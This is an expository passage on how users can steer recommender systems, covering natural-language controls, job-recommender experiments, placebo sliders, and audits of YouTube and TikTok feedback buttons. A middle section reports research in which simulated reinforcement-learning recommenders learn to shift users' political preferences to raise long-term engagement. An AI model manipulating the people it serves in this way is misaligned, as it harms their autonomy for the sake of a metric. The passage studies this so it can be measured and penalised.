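These methods can pursue goals that re-ranking handles badly, because they adapt the predictions themselves. However, each setting in effect creates a different model, so testing the recommender at one setting may reveal little about how it behaves at another. The weights also needn't be set by users, as in CMR, where the platform sets them.

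### Instructions in plain language

CTRL-Rec, by Carroll and colleagues, lets people type what they want. It adds one term to the usual score:

score(u, i, r) = base(u, i) + w·v(u, i, r)

Here base(u, i) is the ordinary weighted sum of user u's predicted reactions to item i, r is the user's request, and v estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item given that request. The weight w sets the trade-off between engagement and the request, and at w = 0 the recommender ignores the request.

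Calculating v is the difficult part. A language model could judge how well each item fits the request, but that would take a separate query for every item, and large platforms have billions. The researchers instead had a language model score sample pairs of requests and films in advance, producing 220,000 training examples, and trained two smaller models to imitate its scores. One turns the user and the request into a vector, the other turns the film into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors approximates v. The system can compute the film vectors beforehand, so a new request needs only one new vector. This is fast enough for the retrieval stage, so a request can bring in films that the engagement-based system would not have retrieved.

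Adding the raw scores worked poorly in practice, so the researchers ranked all the films once by engagement and once by fit to the request, then blended the two ranks with w at 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, one place in the request ranking counts as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. Engagement can still change the order because the MovieLens data include about 87,000 films. A film that ranks 1st for the request and 40,000th for engagement gets a blended rank of about 201, so it appears below a film that ranks 100th for the request and 500th for engagement, which gets 102.

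Carroll and colleagues tested the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for their ideal recommendations with filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the same filters plus plain-language requests. The first four measures below are average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests |
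|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Films they had already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Films they marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and interest were not statistically significant. The paper takes the last row to mean that requests don't reduce engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate drop. The researchers recruited film enthusiasts, partly through personal connections, and participants didn't have to watch anything they chose. Still, the gain in ease of expression is large, and the comments help explain it. People described moods that fit no genre, and one kept her request vague because she didn't want exactly what she asked for.

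A user can type a topic into the text box, such as "movies with a green ogre", or an objective, such as films they will later judge worthwhile. But v comes from a language model's assessment of a film summary and doesn't include anyone's later judgement, so the system would find films that sound worthwhile. To predict what a particular user will think afterwards, it would need data from people who had watched the films and said whether they were glad they did. The method also can't yet handle requests about the whole list, such as half comedies and half documentaries.

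### Which stage people want to control

In *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account*, Harambam, Makhortykh and colleagues (2019) asked 21 Dutch news readers in four focus groups about controls at three stages of recommendation. They demonstrated a mock news site with placeholder text for articles. The input control showed a summary of the person's reading history with sliders for topics. The process control offered a choice of six algorithms, and the output control re-sorted the finished list.

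Participants liked the input control, especially because they could compare what they had been reading with what they wanted to read. They were most enthusiastic about choosing an algorithm. The output control was the least popular, and one person said it gave no real control, "just over the ranking".

Three of the six algorithms had technical descriptions: collaborative filtering, content-based and random. The other three were presented as characters: the Explorer offered news from unexplored territory, the Diplomat news from the other ideological side, and the Wizard surprises. One participant, who was interested in politics, looked forward to the Wizard finding an excellent review of a political film. But the Wizard put articles in random order, so it was in effect the same as the "random" option. (On MovieLens, the Wizard was the most accurate algorithm.) The Diplomat had no information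 about ideology. It alternated between articles popular with readers similar to the user and articles popular with dissimilar readers.

People evidently want to choose objectives, but these discussions can't show how well they would choose. Several participants recognised the problem. One asked how the Diplomat could know their political leaning, and another objected, "They decide for me what is 'broad' news."

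### Jobs people would like and jobs they could get

A poor recommendation matters more for jobs than for films, because a jobseeker may spend weeks on applications that go nowhere. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, run with France's public employment service, that compared recommenders with different objectives. The researchers assigned the objectives at random rather than letting jobseekers choose, so the results show how each objective affects the recommendations and how jobseekers respond to them.

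The first recommender looks for jobs the jobseeker would like. It scores each vacancy between 0 and 1 by comparing it with what the jobseeker has asked for and can offer. The second looks for jobs the jobseeker could get. It is a neural network trained on past hires to score the vacancy that led to a job above the others. Their rankings differ greatly. On average, the top vacancy in one ranking comes 2,027th or 4,403rd in the other, depending on the direction of the comparison.

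In March 2022, 18,947 jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region each saw ten vacancies. Some got a "would like" list, ranked only by fit, or a "could get" list, ranked only by predicted chance of being hired. Others got one of three mixtures, which kept the top quarter, half or three quarters of the vacancies by chance of being hired and sorted those by fit. The "would like" list had an average fit of 0.77 and a predicted success rate of 5.4% per application, compared with 0.58 and 10.0% for the "could get" list.

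So a jobseeker who switched from the first objective to the second would nearly double their predicted chance per application, but the jobs would match their wishes and skills much less well. How much the higher chance is worth depends on the cost of failure. In the researchers' model, a job is worth applying for only if its appeal exceeds a threshold that includes the term

(cost of applying + cost of rejection) / chance of success

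When the chance is 5%, this term is 20 times the combined cost, and when the chance is 10%, it is 10 times. Someone who takes every rejection badly, or whose benefits are about to run out, has more reason to choose "could get", while someone who already has a job and wants a better one has more reason to choose "would like".

The best list for most people is probably neither of these. Participants gave their highest ratings to the half-and-half mixture, and they clicked on it about 15% more often than on the "would like" list, where the click rate was 4.2%. The model helps explain why. It values showing someone a vacancy at

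p × [−log(1 − a)]

where a is the chance that the person would apply and p is the chance of being hired if they do. The second factor rises faster than a does, because people are most likely to apply for jobs that they would gain a lot from. Here are three imaginary vacancies:

| Vacancy | Would apply (a) | Hired if they apply (p) | Applies and is hired | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 0.80% | 0.0161 |
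| B | 25% | 7% | 1.75% | 0.0201 |
| C | 50% | 3% | 1.50% | 0.0208 |

A recommender that predicts applications puts job A first, and one that predicts hires puts job B first, but the jobseeker does best with job C. If the menu offered only "jobs I would like" and "jobs I could get", neither option would put job C first.

In practice the difference between hires and value was small, because people applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw. When a is that low, −log(1 − a) is almost equal to a, so the last two columns give nearly the same order. In June 2023, a second experiment with 30,973 jobseekers tested recommenders that took predicted applications into account. People applied for about twice as many of the jobs on the two best lists as on the "would like" list. Hires were too rare to say much about, at 0.42 per thousand recommendations on the "would like" list. One mixture roughly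 tripled that rate, but the statistical evidence for the increase is weak.

A slider for choosing between the mixtures would be easy to make but misleading. The pure "could get" list and the mixtures that kept a quarter or half of the vacancies were fairly similar in fit and predicted success. Most of the change in predicted success came between the half and three-quarter mixtures. A jobseeker who moved the slider from the "could get" end to the middle might see little difference and conclude that it didn't work. Showing the average fit and predicted chance of success next to each setting would help.

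Two further drawbacks would be hard for a jobseeker to see. If many people choose "could get", the system may send them all to the same vacancies and lower everyone's chances. The model doesn't account for this effect. The network that predicts hires also uses age, sex and number of children as inputs. If employers in the past preferred men for certain jobs, a woman who asks for jobs she could get may see fewer of those jobs.

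### Stated or revealed preferences

When people's stated wishes conflict with their behaviour, a recommender has to prioritise one or the other. One argument for prioritising behaviour is that people describe themselves as they would like to be. The participants who asked for diversity and then passed it over may have done this. People also state only a few of their preferences, so a system that ignored their behaviour would have little information about what they want.

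The case for using stated wishes is that behaviour depends heavily on what the recommender has already shown, and can't reveal an interest that someone hopes to develop. Even a deliberate action like applying for a job shows only that applying seemed worth the trouble, not how much the person stood to gain. Bied and colleagues treat this as an example of the "inversion problem", the difficulty of working back from what people do to what they want.

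Experiments often favour optimising for behaviour because they measure success by clicks. If someone asks for fewer of the videos they can't resist, and the system shows them fewer, their clicks will fall. The control then counts as a failure even though it did what they wanted. It would be fairer to ask people a month later whether they were glad of the setting, but none of these studies did so.

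In the French experiment, the list that relied most on what jobseekers had asked for got the fewest clicks and the lowest ratings. This is not clear evidence against stated preferences, because jobseekers supplied only the facts, such as their occupation and the lowest wage they would accept, and the employment service decided how much each one mattered. Occupation and skills each had a weight of 0.332, the wage 0.066, and the type and length of contract 0.003. A match on occupation therefore counted more than 100 times as much as a match on contract, even for someone who wanted a permanent contract above all.

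A sensible approach is to let people state the objective and use their behaviour to make predictions. Clicks and viewing times are good evidence of which history videos someone will finish, but they shouldn't determine whether finishing videos is the goal. If a person's behaviour keeps contradicting their setting, the system can tell them and ask whether they want to change the setting. Dokoupil and colleagues similarly suggest showing how well each item meets each objective, so that people can learn what their settings mean and revise them.

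### Who writes the menu

In all of these studies, users could choose an objective, but the researchers or the organisation running the service decided which objectives to offer and what their names meant. They decided that the Diplomat would use reading histories, that MovieLens would always take some account of popularity, and that a contract would count for 0.003.

CTRL-Rec lets users ask for anything in plain language instead of choosing from a menu, but someone else sets w, which determines how much a request counts. Carroll and colleagues expect platforms to tune w, and mention that platforms could easily let users do it. If a company tunes w with A/B tests that measure time spent in the app, requests will count only to the extent that granting them keeps people there, so people who ask for a less absorbing feed will get the least help.

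Some of the pressure to offer better options comes from outside the company. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, and some networks let other developers supply feeds. A useful test of a company's own menu is whether it includes an option that would cost the company money, such as ranking hotels without regard to commission or ending a session when the user has seen enough. If every option is equally profitable, the company has probably left out some that its users would want.

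## What remains hidden in the model

In the example with items A, B and C, a user who puts all the weight on "worth the time" sees C, B, A. That order is only as good as the predictions used to produce it, and those come from a model the company has already trained for its own purposes.

Suppose the items are videos. Few people answer surveys, so the company trains the model on a more plentiful signal and counts a video as worth the time whenever someone watches it to the end. Video A is a 20-second clip that hints at a surprise but never delivers it. People like this user find it worth their time in only 20% of viewings but finish it in 60%, so the model predicts 0.60. For simplicity, assume the predictions for B and C stay at 0.50 and 0.55. The user now sees A, C, B, with the worst video at the top, and nothing on the screen shows the error.

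Moving the slider doesn't help. If v is the weight on "worth the time" and 1 − v is the weight on clicks, the scores are:

- A: 0.30 + 0.30v
- B: 0.20 + 0.30v
- C: 0.10 + 0.45v

A comes first at every value of v from 0 to 1. C still overtakes B when v passes two thirds, as it did with the correct predictions, so a user who tests the slider will see the list change and may well conclude that the slider works.

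More training wouldn't help either. Cross-entropy, the standard penalty for such predictions, is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true frequency of whatever the company counted. Since 60% of these people finish the clip, a better model's prediction would be even closer to 0.60.

Meta has measured an error of this kind. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (Meta, 2026) describes surveys that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Meta's earlier methods for identifying interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning viewers confirmed fewer than half of the matches. *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports that a new model trained on the survey answers raised precision to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches were still wrong. These figures are hard to judge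 without knowing what share of all videos people rated as a match. If it was about 48%, the earlier methods did no better than chance.

Some platforms' ranking models don't predict how worthwhile a post will be to a user, so a user who cares about this has no such prediction to weight more heavily. In the notes to its May code release, X (2026) lists only predictions of user actions, such as lingering on a post or blocking its author.

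### What never reaches the ranking

Suppose there is a fourth video, D, a long interview with a 5% chance of a click and a 90% chance of being worth the time. If the system retrieves only the three videos with the highest chance of a click, it drops D before it applies the user's weights. A user who cares only about whether a video is worth the time would rank D far above the others, but no setting of the weights will make it appear, even if every prediction is correct.

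X's retrieval works somewhat like this for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to X, the system retrieves the posts whose vectors best match one built from the user's characteristics and past engagement. If a person picks a new objective to get away from an old habit, the system may therefore be re-ranking posts it retrieved because of that habit. The geometric limits on what such a system can retrieve apply here too.

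Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code adds retrieval routes for posts and videos that the company considers "evergreen". An internal table lists the posts, but the release doesn't explain how they get onto it. The new routes are off by default in the code, so outsiders can't tell whether X uses them.

A filter's name is weak evidence of what the filter removes. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, whose "safety" blocklist included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

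### Inferences that users never see

X's 2025 code can also label each post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the software can log how many posts of each kind it served to a particular viewer, along with their user ID. The logging is off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what else might use the logs.

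X doesn't tell users about this label, so they can't object if it is wrong. They also couldn't easily prove an error, because the release doesn't define "left" or "right". Grok makes that classification, and the rest of the code receives only the result.

Newer systems may have fewer labels to disclose. X reports that it has removed all hand-engineered features from its recommender, which now learns what is relevant from the sequence of posts a person liked, replied to or shared. Removing a field called "politics" leaves a settings page with nothing to display, but the model can still treat conservative and progressive histories differently.

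Parts of recommenders built around language-model agents may be easier to check. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the internal state of such systems as made up of profiles, memory and latent variables. A user could read and correct a memory written in ordinary language, but usually not the latent variables.

### Weights with uncertain effects

If the candidates and predictions stay the same, giving more weight to "worth the time" guarantees only that the average predicted worth of the top videos won't fall. Their actual worth still can, as video A shows.

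Even this guarantee disappears when the weights are part of training. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Multi-Objective Recommendation via Orthogonal Meta-Learning Enhanced Bayesian Optimization*, trained a recommender on Amazon data about games with different weights for accuracy, diversity and fairness to less popular products. With the fairness weight at 10, they raised the diversity weight in steps and measured how diverse the recommendations were:

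| Diversity weight | Measured diversity |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.64 |

A user who turned this weight up to get more variety would have got less. Wang and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to conflicts between the objectives and to the use of proxies in training. To encourage diversity, the training objective rewarded the model for spreading a user's predicted preferences evenly across product categories, whereas the test measured diversity as the average distance between the vectors of the recommended products. Some of the drop could also be an artefact, because a model that makes all its vectors smaller reduces the distances between them without making the products more alike.

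The system searches for weights by trial and error. It trains a model with one set of weights, measures the results and uses them to choose the next set. This is practical for a company but not for a user adjusting a slider. The system also groups users by their past behaviour and picks weights for each group without asking users what they want.

Users might not get the weights they set. X's 2025 code includes an option, off by default, to multiply the ranking weights by a random factor that depends on the user and the day. If a company did this to weights that users had chosen, the same setting could give different results from one day to the next.

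### Recommenders that change the person choosing

All of this assumes that users' tastes stay the same. But if video A and others like it keep appearing, the user may come to like them and eventually judge them worth the time in 60% of cases. The prediction of 0.60 would then be correct, but only because the recommendations had changed the user's tastes.

A recommender could learn to change people's preferences. The concern is greatest with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward, such as all the clicks in a month, over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase their long-term engagement. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would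 have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. Nobody can run that comparison on a real platform, so they simulated it.

In the simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people more loyal to their own, up to a click rate of 75%. The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning the user's politics. In the second quarter it mainly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and it then gained clicks from their increased loyalty to the left. It used such tampering on every simulated user except the centrist.

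Rough arithmetic shows how this can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles with a 40% click rate would bring 12 clicks. If ten of them are replaced with right-wing articles clicked at 10%, and this is enough to raise the click rate on the remaining twenty to 75%, the total is 1 + 15 = 16. The simulation shows that a standard learning method will find and use such a weakness if it exists. It doesn't show that people react to opposing views in this way, because the researchers built that reaction in.

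*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that ordinary engagement metrics don't account for changes in preferences, so a system that completely overwrote someone's tastes would score well as long as the person stayed engaged. In the paper's simulation, a recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by users' initial tastes, however, the first recommender's choices scored −0.08 and the second's scored 1.99. The second recommender also changed users' tastes, but less.

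The researchers then rewarded the recommender for choosing items that people would also have liked with their original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. The value of the recommendations, judged by people's original tastes, rose to 6.21, while engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real people may change in more complicated ways.

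These findings make some appealing objectives risky. A user might sincerely ask a recommender to maximise their satisfaction over the next year. The recommender could do that by finding better videos or by making the user easier to satisfy. If the second method works, the user will probably approve of the result and keep the setting.

There is now evidence from real users that a feed can change people in ways that outlast it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned people in the United States to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks; 4,965 participants completed it. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm made a small shift, of 0.12 standard deviations, towards more conservative views on policy and current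 events. They were also more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7% against 8.0%). Switching had no detectable effect on which party they supported.

Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Posts from those accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so the algorithm can still influence what people see after they turn it off.

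The two groups may differ in other ways, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default. The experiment also doesn't show user tampering. An algorithm that picked engaging posts, without learning that changing people's views would increase later engagement, could have had the same effect.

Users can try to keep their own tastes by deliberately ignoring some recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models this behavior mathematically. It draws on psychological research suggesting that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change, so consuming less recommended content should let people recover their original preferences. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, since political attitudes showed no such return after seven weeks without the algorithm.

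Another approach is to limit the system's influence directly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how a person's preferences develop under a recommender with how they would develop under a baseline policy, such as one that intervenes as little as possible. The system would add up the differences over time and keep the total within a limit. Nobody can observe the same person under both policies, so the company would have to estimate how the preferences develop under at least one of them, using another model that the user can't see.

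Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Kasirzadeh and Evans warn against using a fixed model of someone's original preferences, because a person who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

### Three faults in a control

A user who puts all the weight on "worth the time" could see video A first for any of three reasons:

| Fault | Why A comes first | What would repair it |
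|---|---|---|
| The control is disconnected | The weights stay at (1, 0), so the system still ranks by clicks | Connecting the control to the ranking |
| The control is connected to the wrong quantity | The model correctly predicts that 60% will finish A | Training a model on people's judgements |
| The control is connected to the right quantity, which the model predicts badly | The model predicts people's judgements, but gives A 0.60 instead of 0.20 | Better survey data or a better model |

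Meta's move to a survey-trained model was an attempt to repair the second fault, and the errors that remain are mostly examples of the third. (A survey question about interests is still not quite a question about worth.)

Suppose the user has corrected every entry in their data and wants videos that are worth their time. If the control is disconnected, their choice never reaches the ranking, and accurate data only improves the prediction of clicks. If the control uses the wrong quantity, accurate data helps the model predict whether they will finish a video rather than whether it is worth their time.

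Correcting the data improves a model's predictions only if wrong data caused the errors. Even with correct data, a model can predict the right quantity badly because of what it learned. For example, the company may have too few survey answers from people with similar tastes, and choosing the objective more sincerely can't supply more answers.

Users can't reliably tell these faults apart by how a control feels. Stray and colleagues cite research in which people didn't notice even large effects of working controls.

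### Drivers and engines

Defenders of closed models can argue that people control cars without understanding engines. This is a good argument against the claim that users must understand the model, since a list of its parameters would not help anyone choose a film.

Drivers can manage without understanding the engine because they can see the road. If the car drifts left, they notice almost at once and correct it, and what they see doesn't depend on the engine. But people using a feed mostly see what the recommender has selected, so when it leaves out a video, the feed looks just as it would if that video had never existed.

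A recommender can also change what its users want, and they may not remember what they wanted before. In the experiment on X, the algorithmic feed changed some people's political views, and turning the algorithm off didn't change other people's views back.

Drivers also depend on other people to inspect what they can't see. Owners of Volkswagen's diesel cars could steer and brake normally while hidden software made the cars pass emissions tests they would otherwise have failed. Owners couldn't tell this from driving, and it took outside testing to expose it. So the analogy supports keeping a model closed to its users only if they can judge the results themselves or someone else can inspect what they can't judge.

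### When visible results are enough

A closed model does little to limit users' control when they can tell whether each item has the quality they want, as with a setting for songs in Portuguese. A wrong prediction then wastes only a few seconds of their time.

Results are less informative when they depend heavily on chance. Suppose the nurse chooses "jobs I could get", which should raise her chance of success per application from 5% to 10%. If the setting works, she still has a 35% chance of being rejected ten times in a row. If it does nothing, the chance is 60%. She would learn very little about the setting from ten rejections, even after weeks of applying.

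Showing users the predictions would help them judge the model's accuracy. Suppose a feed displays a 60% chance that the user will find each of ten videos worth the time, and the user finds only two worth it. If the forecasts were accurate and the videos independent of one another, a result that bad or worse would happen only about 1% of the time, so the user would have good reason to distrust the forecasts. Without them, the user might take two good videos out of ten for bad luck.

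Even with the forecasts, users couldn't see what the system left out or how it treats other people. They would also have trouble judging a feed that had changed their standards. Someone who has come to enjoy clips like A will truthfully report that the "worth the time" setting works.

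## Whether platform controls work in practice

A control's effect is the difference between the feed a user gets and the feed they would have had without using it. Suppose someone presses "Not interested" on every cooking video that appears, and over a week cooking videos fall from 60 of every 200 in their feed to 40. Other things may also have changed the number that week, such as a popular baking contest ending or the platform retraining its model. If the feed would have had 40 cooking videos anyway, the button did nothing, but if it would have had 80, the button halved the number.

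A working button can also look broken. Suppose the count would have risen from 60 to 120 in the weeks before Christmas, but the button holds it to 70. The user will probably still decide that the button is useless.

Users can't directly judge whether a button like "See less like this" works, because they never see the feed they would have had at the same moment if they hadn't pressed it. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, point out that companies seldom document exactly what a control does or give people an easy way to check that it worked. The button's effect is also not immediate and lasts for an unknown time, so users don't know when to look for a change.

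Researchers can get around the problem by randomly giving different people different controls, or by running accounts that behave identically except for one setting.

### Controls that do nothing

For *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues ran an interview study and an online study with an experimental feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. One control was a slider for the popularity of posts, and its fake version shuffled the feed. When the posts didn't match the setting, people often blamed themselves. Some also found reasons why the posts did match, according to Hsu and colleagues' account of the study.

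Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the controls on real social networks had little effect on users' satisfaction. People often relied on their own tricks instead, such as scrolling quickly past things they didn't want.

Hsu and colleagues had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for one minute with no slider, a working popularity slider or a fake one. The working slider sorted the posts by number of likes and showed a different seventh of them at each of its seven positions. The fake one divided the posts into sevenths at random. The self-blame is the most worrying result, because people who think they have misused a broken control have no reason to complain about it. It also makes the increase in satisfaction look less impressive.

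In 2018, the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest average difference between any two versions of the feed was about 0.13 points. People who used a slider were slightly more satisfied, whether it was real or fake, but people who left it alone were not. Shuffling the feed without offering a slider made no practical difference, and neither did a button that only swapped the first two threads. This fits the explanation that people who expect a slider to improve their feed judge the result more kindly. (People decided for themselves whether to use the slider, though, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.)

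The effect may have been smaller because the newer feed scrolled endlessly, so people could find more posts without touching the slider. The 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider had the real benefit of bringing up new ones.

Even a small placebo effect is a problem when evaluating controls by asking users. The working slider barely improved satisfaction either, so ratings can't show whether a control works. Finding out requires measuring what the control does to the feed.

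### YouTube's buttons

In 2022 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback controls with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla describes the method in *Meager and inadequate*. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. In four groups, clicking the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as "Dislike". In the control group, the button was a placebo that sent nothing.

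Research assistants then judged whether the videos in about 40,000 pairs were too similar. Each pair contained a video that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube later recommended to them. Mozilla trained a model on these judgments to assess the remaining pairs. In the control group, about 2.3% of pairs were too similar.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Reduction in unwanted recommendations | Left per 1,000 recommendations |
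|---|---|---|
| None | | 23 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 13 |
| Removal from watch history | 29% | 16 |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 20 |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 20 |

The last column applies Mozilla's percentages to the 2.3% baseline. It is only a rough guide because the percentages come from the human-labelled pairs, which were not a representative sample.

These numbers show that a user could learn little by watching their own feed. A count that averages 23 will often vary by about five by chance, which is more than the effect of "Not interested". Unwanted recommendations also became rarer in the weeks after a rejection, while the effect of the signals stayed about the same. A volunteer whose button did nothing would therefore have seen some improvement and could easily have credited the button.

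YouTube promises something more specific with "Don't recommend channel" than with its other controls, but it didn't always keep that promise. In the control group, about 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. Among people whose click sent "Don't recommend channel", the rate was 0.1%. Some of them may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

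Mozilla concluded that the controls were inadequate. YouTube replied that they are not meant to filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. This is a fair point about some of the pairs. In one of Mozilla's examples, a person rejected a list of scary film endings and later got a list of scary opening scenes, and someone could reasonably dislike the first and enjoy the second. But the reply doesn't explain why people kept getting videos from channels they had asked YouTube to stop recommending.

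"Not interested" came last in Mozilla's experiment but worked best in a second test, from August 2022. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used sock-puppet accounts that each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the American political right or atheists' criticism of religion, and then repeatedly tried to get rid of the topic with a single method. "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage.

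Both results may be right. Liu and colleagues' accounts pressed the button whenever the topic appeared, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose to and could keep watching similar videos in between. Liu and colleagues' figure also covers only the homepage, while Mozilla's count included the recommendations shown beside a playing video. Mozilla found the controls weaker there, and none of Liu and colleagues' methods significantly reduced the topic there. So persistent use of "Not interested" can probably clear a topic from the homepage, while a few clicks during ordinary use achieve little. Neither study tested this directly by varying the number of clicks.

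Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube. Respondents who had tried the buttons thought "Don't recommend channel" was more effective than "Not interested". That contradicts the researchers' own experiment but matches Mozilla's.

### TikTok accounts with the same history

Ordinary sock-puppet accounts soon develop different histories because each one gets different videos from the start. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solved this on TikTok by cloning accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok as one account watched and skipped videos, then altered the data to look as if it came from a new account and sent it again. The new account acquired the same viewing history without playing any videos.

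To check that this worked, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 recommendations for each, without reporting any reactions. The clones got about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than accounts with no history. The feeds weren't identical because TikTok adds some randomness, but the clones come close to providing the comparison that users lack.

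The researchers first tested the controls on cooking videos, using six clones of one account, two for each behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not interested". This last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The clones that used the button watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the button outweighed the interest signalled by watching.

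In this test, the button did about as much as a user could reasonably expect from the label "Not interested". It doesn't block a subject altogether. With cooking at 4.75% of videos, a person who scrolls through 200 still sees nine or ten about it. That hardly matters with recipes, but the same share of dieting videos could matter a great deal to someone trying to avoid them.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic. Each run had three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then watched every video on the topic that appeared in its feed. In the second, clones of that account either skipped videos on the topic or marked them "Not interested". In the third, half of the clones continued doing this and the other half went back to watching the videos.

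Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if a clone that resumed watching videos on the topic then got significantly more of them than its partner, which kept rejecting them.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed after showing interest | 44.5% | 38% | 44.5% |
| Share of feed without showing interest | 8.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Runs in which the button beat skipping | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
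| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapses after using the button | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Accounts relapsed in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. The button's effect seems to last longer, but watching again can override it.

Whether it is a failure for the feed to return to a topic depends on the user. Somebody who got bored with cooking and then took it up again would want to see cooking videos again. Somebody who is trying to stop gambling and watches a few betting videos in a weak moment would not want more of them, and TikTok can't distinguish these two people by what they watch. A setting that lasted until the user changed it would serve the second person much better than one that a few videos can undo.

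The experiment can't show whether the button's effect fades by itself, because every account that stopped pressing it also started watching the topic again instead of skipping it. The relapse counts may be too low, because each comparison involved just two accounts and the researchers required 99% confidence. If the account that kept rejecting the topic saw 10 such videos out of 200, the other would have had to see about 25 to count as a relapse. The count for sports betting could be low because TikTok restricts gambling content or because there are fewer such videos to recommend.

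Simulated users also have limits that more runs wouldn't remove. These accounts only watched, skipped and pressed "Not interested", whereas real people also like, comment, share and follow. The accounts never forgot to reject a video and never found a new interest to replace the old one. They used a language model to identify on-topic videos, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a check against human judgments. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results. They consider their findings compatible with many TikTok users' reports that the button doesn't work, because a statistically significant effect can still fall short of what people expect.

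Results like these also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and found that many of their results were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. For example, earlier research had found that following a creator was among the strongest influences on the feed, but in the new tests simply watching videos was a stronger signal. A test of a control is therefore evidence about the platform as it was that month, and someone has to keep repeating it. (European law requires the largest platforms to undergo regular audits.)

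### Explanations that don't fit the facts

An explanation from the platform might help users who can't see the feed they would otherwise have had. TikTok lets people look up why it recommended a video. For instance, a user who learned that a video appeared because of an old search could delete that search.

This works only if the explanations are true. Simulated accounts are a good way to check, because researchers know everything such an account has done. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) describes such an audit, which found that a significant number of TikTok's explanations were illogical.

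Users can catch some of these errors themselves. Someone who has never commented on anything will know that an app is wrong to explain a recommendation with "commented on similar videos". Users can't check "you watched similar videos" in the same way, because they have watched thousands and don't know how the system measures similarity. A wrong explanation can be worse than none, because a user may spend time changing behaviour that had nothing to do with the recommendation.

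### Measuring how well a recommender can be steered

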